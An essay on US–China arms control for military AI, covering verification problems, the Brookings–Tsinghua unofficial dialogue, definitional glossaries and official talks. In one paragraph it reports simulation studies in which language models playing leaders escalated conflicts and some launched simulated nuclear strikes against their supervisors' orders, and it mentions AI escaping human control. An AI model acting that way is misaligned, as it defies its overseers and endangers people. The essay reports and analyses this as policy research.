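Kahl objects to AI treaties because of what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem". His objection draws on research into dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* describes two factors that affect whether states can control such a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the economy and the armed forces. AI is a hard case on both counts, unlike long-range missiles, which are an easy one.

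Satellites could count missile silos to verify SALT limits because silos take a long time to build and have no civilian use. If two governments banned drones that choose their own targets, satellites could count the drones on an airfield but could not see which ones ran the banned software.

The civilian half of Kahl's problem is that software with military uses, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may sit on both civilian and military networks, so finding it does not show what its owner intends. Letting inspectors read a drone's code would help only a little, because the owner could load different code after the inspectors left. It would also show a rival how the weapon finds targets and perhaps how to fool it.

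The superpowers solved one problem of lookalike weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Nobody has found an equivalent physical sign of what a piece of software will do.

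Some researchers would therefore check the hardware. Daley considers an agreement under which China and the United States would declare any training run above a set amount of computation. Developers build a model's abilities during training. Large runs need data centers full of specialized chips, and these centers use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Hatz cites work suggesting that this could make verification manageable, though chips are harder to detect than uranium and anyone with a trained model can copy it. Even a perfect count of training runs would not show whether an army had put a finished model into a drone.

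Monitoring a country's chips also reveals secrets, because records that prove compliance might show a rival how fast the country can mobilize its computing power. The inspected government then restricts access, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more, and the cycle repeats. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that didn't cover underground tests. China and the United States could likewise limit only what they can observe, but this would leave out most of what matters in an AI weapon.

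The United States and China could also sign a treaty without verification, as states did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, claims that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat (NIPP 2026). It cites cheating by Germany after the Versailles Treaty and by the Soviet Union. Those cases show that states sometimes cheat, which explains why the US Senate would be unlikely to accept China's word, but they don't show that China plans to cheat.

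For now, treaties that cap or ban AI in weapons are unworkable because compliance is too hard to check. Hotlines can work despite this problem, and either country could check advance notice of a drone exercise by watching the exercise. Promises about software are harder to check. At the January 2025 Brookings event, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, said that states ended up accusing one another of breaking norms for behavior in cyberspace because nobody could verify that others were following them. An unverifiable pledge on AI could leave relations worse than no pledge would.

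### Private companies

Governments built and guarded nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead the development of AI. Kissinger and Allison expected competing companies to give too little weight to national interests. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the US military used to drive technological modernization and now depends far more on civilian firms. American officials may be reluctant to slow those firms because they want the military advantage the firms provide.

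Governments can still regulate companies through arms control, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens commercial chemical plants to inspection. Under the agreement Daley describes, national law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep records that inspectors could check. The companies would gain a say over the details and a reason to lobby against them. This would make a treaty slower and harder to ratify, but not impossible.

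The objection is much weaker for rules about how armed forces behave. A company may write the software in an autonomous missile, but a military buys and deploys the missile and decides whether a person must approve each launch. Two defense ministries could agree, without any company's permission, to keep a person in charge when their ships or aircraft meet. They would need engineers to explain what their systems can do, and engineers can join an unofficial dialogue more easily than a formal negotiation.

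### More than two powers

The superpowers could make nuclear rules together because they owned nearly all the weapons. Kissinger and Allison thought in 2023 that China and the United States were in a similar position, as the only countries able to train the most sophisticated models. Su and Jia answer that the technology spreads anyway. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets others download and build on its models, as evidence that technology blockades do not work.

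Only a few organizations can build the most advanced models, but many countries can put a less capable one into a cheap drone. A US–China ban on autonomous drones would not bind Russia, Turkey or Israel, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to be the only one without them. One possible solution comes from nuclear history, when the superpowers agreed on rules for other countries, partly to protect their own position. Those rules worked because building a bomb required scarce material and large plants, which a group using a downloaded model does not need.

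In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), formerly Biden's national security adviser, sees an opportunity for dialogue in a difference between nuclear weapons and AI. He notes that nuclear arms control dealt mainly with states threatening each other, while AI also exposes both countries to terrorists and to systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Edelman also thinks both governments worry about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The two governments can discuss these threats without either having to weaken its own armed forces.

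The number of countries involved is a serious obstacle to a general ban on AI-enabled weapons, but it matters little for preventing an accident between China and the United States. If an encounter between a Chinese drone and an American destroyer near Taiwan leads to a misunderstanding, the two governments need a way to talk, regardless of what other countries, such as Turkey, are doing.

### A danger both sides can picture

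In 1962, according to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation could kill 62 million Americans even after a successful US first strike. No one can produce a comparable figure for military AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is.

Su and Jia argue that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but may not know where it is, while with AI, regulators and everyone else are in a state of "common ignorance", unable to foresee what will go wrong or where. They add that great-power competition in AI has no agreed "bottom line" of risk and that AI has had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Few governments will give up a useful weapon when their own experts disagree about the danger.

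A narrower fear, of weapons that no person can overrule, might be enough for talks. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country has an interest in its adversary keeping people in control, because a fully autonomous system might be more dangerous than hostile officers. The United States would then have reason to want Chinese officers to be able to overrule a faulty sensor, as Petrov did.

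Experiments may also make the danger easier to picture. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate conflicts early on, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. A later study of 12 newer models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Simulations differ from real command centers, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. But Chinese and American researchers could repeat such tests and compare results without revealing how their countries' weapons work.

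The lack of fear is a strong reason to doubt that either country would sign a demanding treaty soon. It affects how urgent talks seem more than whether they are possible. "Common ignorance" is even a reason to meet, because one country may have seen a failure that the other has not. But Hatz cites research on past nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing more complex safety technology required more trust, because explaining it could expose sensitive information.

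### The pace of AI

Kissinger and Allison argued that AI develops too fast for lengthy negotiations, and they shared Allen's view that restraints had to come early. By 2026 the chance for early restraints had largely passed. Fujimoto and Benz describe US plans to use AI across military command systems, as well as partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies.

Sullivan's experience shows that even simple diplomacy can be slow. Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Leading AI companies now replace their best models more than once a year. A technical treaty would take longer to negotiate and might be out of date before it took effect. Daley's computation threshold illustrates this risk, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training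 computation. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation on each question.

Rapid progress in AI does less damage to agreements about conduct. A rule that a person must approve each shot means the same thing whichever model is aiming the weapon. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that states have often cooperated successfully through non-binding agreements or without any formal agreement. Fujimoto and Benz favor arms control but concede that its time "may not be now" and point to confidence-building measures. Edelman said in July 2026 that he was hearing from Beijing, too, that the technology was moving faster than government. If both governments believe that, they have a reason to start with measures that do not depend on predicting what AI will be able to do in five years.

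### China's own nuclear record

Fu recommends learning from nuclear arms control, but China has mostly refused to take part in it. The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) reported in October that Donald Trump wanted disarmament talks with China and Russia, but that Beijing did not, giving its usual reason that its arsenal is too far behind. Russia is also an obstacle. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for official disarmament talks, either with Washington alone or with China included.

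NIPP argues that Beijing favors arms control on AI only when it restrains others, claiming that China is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else down. But China's nuclear record shows that a country that is behind may also refuse limits, because they can make its inferiority permanent. A freeze on AI that all sides observed would do the same. NIPP's argument is therefore strongest if China would break the rules while others kept them, but NIPP has not shown that it would.

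China's behavior is more consistent than critics suggest. It rejects ceilings and inspections of its nuclear forces but accepts declarations and shared vocabulary. Xiao noted at the January 2025 event that the five recognized nuclear powers, including China, published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. Fu proposes much the same kind of cooperation on AI, so her recommendation is both more sincere and more modest than it first appears.

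China's nuclear record therefore counts heavily against an AI treaty with inspections, and less heavily against talks. Beijing suspended nuclear consultations in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks during a crisis, when the two countries would need them most. The 2024 statement on human control counts in favor of talks. Sullivan recalls that Chinese officials were skeptical of American risk-reduction proposals, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. China still agreed to the statement, although this meant differing visibly from Moscow.

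## The unofficial US–China dialogues since 2019 and what they produced

In July 2019, CISS ran a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian recounted this at the January 2025 event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round met in Beijing in October 2019. Meserole recalled that AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had caused alarm around the world. Talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals, and the two governments barely discussed the subject with each other.

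The dialogue has received money from two private funders: the Minderoo Foundation, a charity set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute, the Los Angeles think tank that publishes Noema. Kahl's American team includes former officials, academics and technology experts. Xiao said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round.

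The teams had met 11 times by January 2025. CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 members met in Munich for the 14th round on February 11–12, 2026. There had been no further rounds by June, when Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew on the talks for a set of essays in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Around the start of July, Xiao and Edelman jointly presented the dialogue's work at a UN conference in Geneva.

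The early rounds were about weapons, but by the time the teams met in Dubai in November 2025, they were sorting AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's account of the 13th round (2025). In Munich they discussed AI systems that escape human control and the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors. Neither government wants these things to happen, so they are easier to discuss than weapons that both armed forces are building. The dialogue may therefore last longer but do less about weapons.

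### How the experts talk

The teams published nothing for the first 14 months. Meserole thought this privacy took pressure off the participants, and that dinners and side conversations were a powerful way to build trust. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on how AI can fail. Meserole valued these because Americans who believe that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers will expect China to rush out unsafe weapons, and will be tempted to cut corners themselves to keep up. The memos weakened the argument for cutting corners, at least among their readers.

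Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the group, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. She didn't say which country owned the weapon. When the experts met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that their choices showed what each considered most dangerous. These exercises are a good way to get people past their prepared statements, but they leave out a large part of a real crisis, in which everyone would know whose weapon it was and both governments would face an angry public.

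### Four topics and three agreements

Fu and Allen reported in December 2020 that the first three rounds, held in Beijing, Munich and online, covered four topics. The experts discussed whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how proportionality and human oversight could prevent escalation. They also discussed what data armies should be allowed to train such weapons on and whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's data. Finally, they discussed what China and the United States should do about international norms.

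Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, which means training the weapons' developers and operators and holding them responsible. They also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue. Both wanted more testing and more research into AI whose decisions people can explain.

The agreements are much vaguer than the questions. The experts named no forbidden target, AI-free zone or protected category of data. An American official could accept the second point without changing anything, because the word "appropriate" is also in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require an operator to approve each shot.

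### Two glossaries

The experts kept finding that they used the same words differently, so each team wrote its own glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that this was meant to let readers compare the two sets of definitions, and that the teams did not try to agree on shared ones. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), appeared on August 30, 2024, and the team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese side's account, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), records that the two teams proposed 20 risk-related terms in February 2025 and that each defined nine of them.

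The teams compared definitions their governments had already published for "autonomous weapon", one of the first six terms they discussed. The American definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. China's definition, from a paper for UN weapons talks in April 2018, is far narrower. It covers only weapons that are lethal and indiscriminate, act without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used similar criteria for what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

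A ship's gun that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is therefore autonomous under the US definition but not under China's. In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build. An American who didn't know that definition would think China had conceded a great deal.

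Some of the American definitions are less useful. The glossary defines a risk as "catastrophic" only if the event would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's population (about 280 million people in China) or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The American team also defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using force. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to build a "relationship of strategic stability", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), but that agreement uses the phrase in its looser Chinese sense.

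Schneider pointed out another limit in January 2025. The United States had published its policies on military AI, but the American team was still waiting for comparable documents from China. When a government has published little, its experts have to supply definitions that may not match what its armed forces think.

### A crisis in four phases

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* contains the dialogue's most detailed proposals. It divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. For example, glare might distort the sensor of a patrol drone (initiation), causing it to fire on a foreign coast guard ship (action) and kill several sailors (effect). The other country might then shoot down every drone nearby (response), perhaps with an automated system that makes its own mistake and starts the sequence again. CISS posted Xiao's reply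 to Sisson on November 18, 2025.

The attacked country sees the action and its effect, but a technical failure and a deliberate attack can look the same, so it has to guess what initiated the action. Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use that could start a crisis. She suggests ranking the dangers by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how close a weapon is to entering service, and she sees no reason to trust any one method more than the others.

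Kahl's proposals would act at different points in this sequence:

- a shared list of the ways AI systems fail, and shared definitions of dangerous military actions
- exchanges about how each side tests its systems, without handing over code
- advance notice of exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and a report afterwards on safety lessons
- standard procedures for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled system does something unintended
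- a promise not to fake official communications with AI, and agreed ways to check that a voice or text is genuine
- a rule that a person must authorize any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications

The checks on voices and texts look the easiest to adopt, because both governments could test them during ordinary calls without revealing anything about their weapons. The promise about nuclear command would be much harder to rely on, because intelligence services want access to the command networks and a country might not discover that its rival had broken the promise until a war began.

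Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wrote that in many systems that supposedly keep a person in control, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval. A sailor with only two seconds to press "yes" would still satisfy Kahl's rule on authorization. Sun wants governments to be able to demonstrate that human control is real, but this is hard because software is difficult to inspect. He also proposed keeping logs of AI errors, which each armed force could do on its own.

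The two Chinese authors, Sun and Xiao, both called for "red lines" but used the term differently. Sun meant military uses of AI that countries should forbid. Xiao meant subjects too sensitive for the United States and China to cooperate on, and he asked both sides to stop adding to them.

Xiao's call to rebuild trust rests on the view that China and the United States are caught in a security dilemma. Qi Haotian, who wrote the essay on military AI for Xiao and colleagues, partly disagrees, arguing that neither country is merely defending its position, since both hope AI will change the balance in their favor. If Qi is right, reassurance will achieve less than Xiao expects. Kahl's measures would still make sense, because a country that wants to win an arms race can also want to avoid an unplanned war.

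### The statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't specify how much an AI system may contribute before that decision, for example by warning of incoming missiles or recommending a response. Neither government can check what the other does. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

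Members of the dialogue had reached the same view earlier. Two months after Lima, Kahl said they were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that they had caused the endorsement. Forrest, who helps pay for the talks, went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

The dates don't support Forrest. The first glossary came out less than three months before the Lima meeting, but Sullivan has said the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Negotiations must therefore have started by late 2023, before the Brookings article made the experts' view public on April 5, 2024. The experts could have influenced officials privately before then. Brookings says they worked discreetly partly so that the two governments would gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

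If the experts changed anyone's mind about human control over nuclear weapons, it was probably in Beijing, because American officials didn't need the idea from them. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed themselves to such control in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Pentagon repeated the American commitment in its nuclear posture review that October. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

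It is also unclear who had the idea first. The essays of December 2020 don't include nuclear decisions among the points agreed, and Brookings does not say when the experts reached their understanding. They may have reached it before July 2022, or they may have adopted a principle that three governments had already announced. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter article from May 2026, instead credits the statement to official talks in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks also took place after the negotiations had begun.

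The sequence of events fits three explanations equally well. The experts' discussions may have made agreement easier, American diplomats may have persuaded China, or Beijing may have accepted a promise that required no change because it had no plan to let a machine launch its missiles. A Chinese official's account of how Beijing decided could settle the matter.

### The official talks

The Geneva meeting on May 14, 2024 was the only official US–China dialogue on AI under Biden. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China center and takes part in the unofficial dialogue, called it "shambolic" in the July 2026 Brookings podcast. He said the diplomats had not prepared, so the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve. Their public accounts fit his description. Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had protested against American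 restrictions on its technology. Sun sees the meeting more favorably, as the one that made AI a "standing item" between the governments, but they did not hold another such meeting for more than two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that the two teams had discussed AI around their trade consultations. Three days later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described this as the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held one in Geneva.

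Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese announcement, however, uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

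Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In an emergency, such as a Chinese drone behaving strangely near an American ship, an officer in Beijing would have to decide whether it counted as an incident before anyone called, and admitting to a fault might be embarrassing. Kahl's shared list of failures and his standard procedures would help, but it is unclear whether the channel covers the armed forces at all.

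On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and their governments described the result differently. Thorbecke points out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account had one line on AI. That line called for better communication and for keeping AI "always under human control", but didn't mention weapons. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

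Bessent was more specific, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the presidents agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions". Only the first phrase would cover a single drone firing on a boat. China's one line on AI mentions neither. Until China confirms the agreement in writing, Bessent's remark is evidence of what Washington believes it heard. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

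### Doubts about talking

Several other unofficial dialogues cover some of the same topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, held its 15th annual security dialogue in October 2025, according to its *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue*. That month, the committee's digital economy group went further than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams by producing a joint text with recommendations to both governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). CUSEF supports a dialogue on strategic stability whose members discuss AI's effects on nuclear security. Some meetings, known as Track 1.5, include both officials and outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing in August 2026.

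Hass said he had heard doubts about such talks both inside and outside government. Edelman, who has also served in government, replied that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies. Outsiders can do that work, and both governments can deny any connection with it. This is a fair account of what Track II can offer, but the deniability, while useful, makes the influence of such talks almost impossible to prove.

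Other skeptics also doubt the official talks. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that the September summit would bring little agreement on AI. They were mostly right, since the summit produced a dialogue and a channel but no limits. Thorbecke called Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement "the lowest imaginable bar". She expects more from companies and researchers in both countries, who could share safety findings without a treaty. Sharing findings might help with AI that escapes control, but companies can't make commitments about how a navy will behave.

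Hass responded to impatience by calling progress "very jagged", with sudden advances following meetings that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but almost any record could be defended this way. Xiao, who helps run the dialogue, was more critical. He said in January 2025 that it had built understanding among the experts, but that political tension had limited its progress and made confidence-building measures harder to establish.

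In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials make a more self-interested case for talking, arguing that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably attends for the same reason. Each side therefore has to tell the other enough to prevent an accident without revealing how to defeat its weapons, which gets harder as their discussions of failures become more useful.
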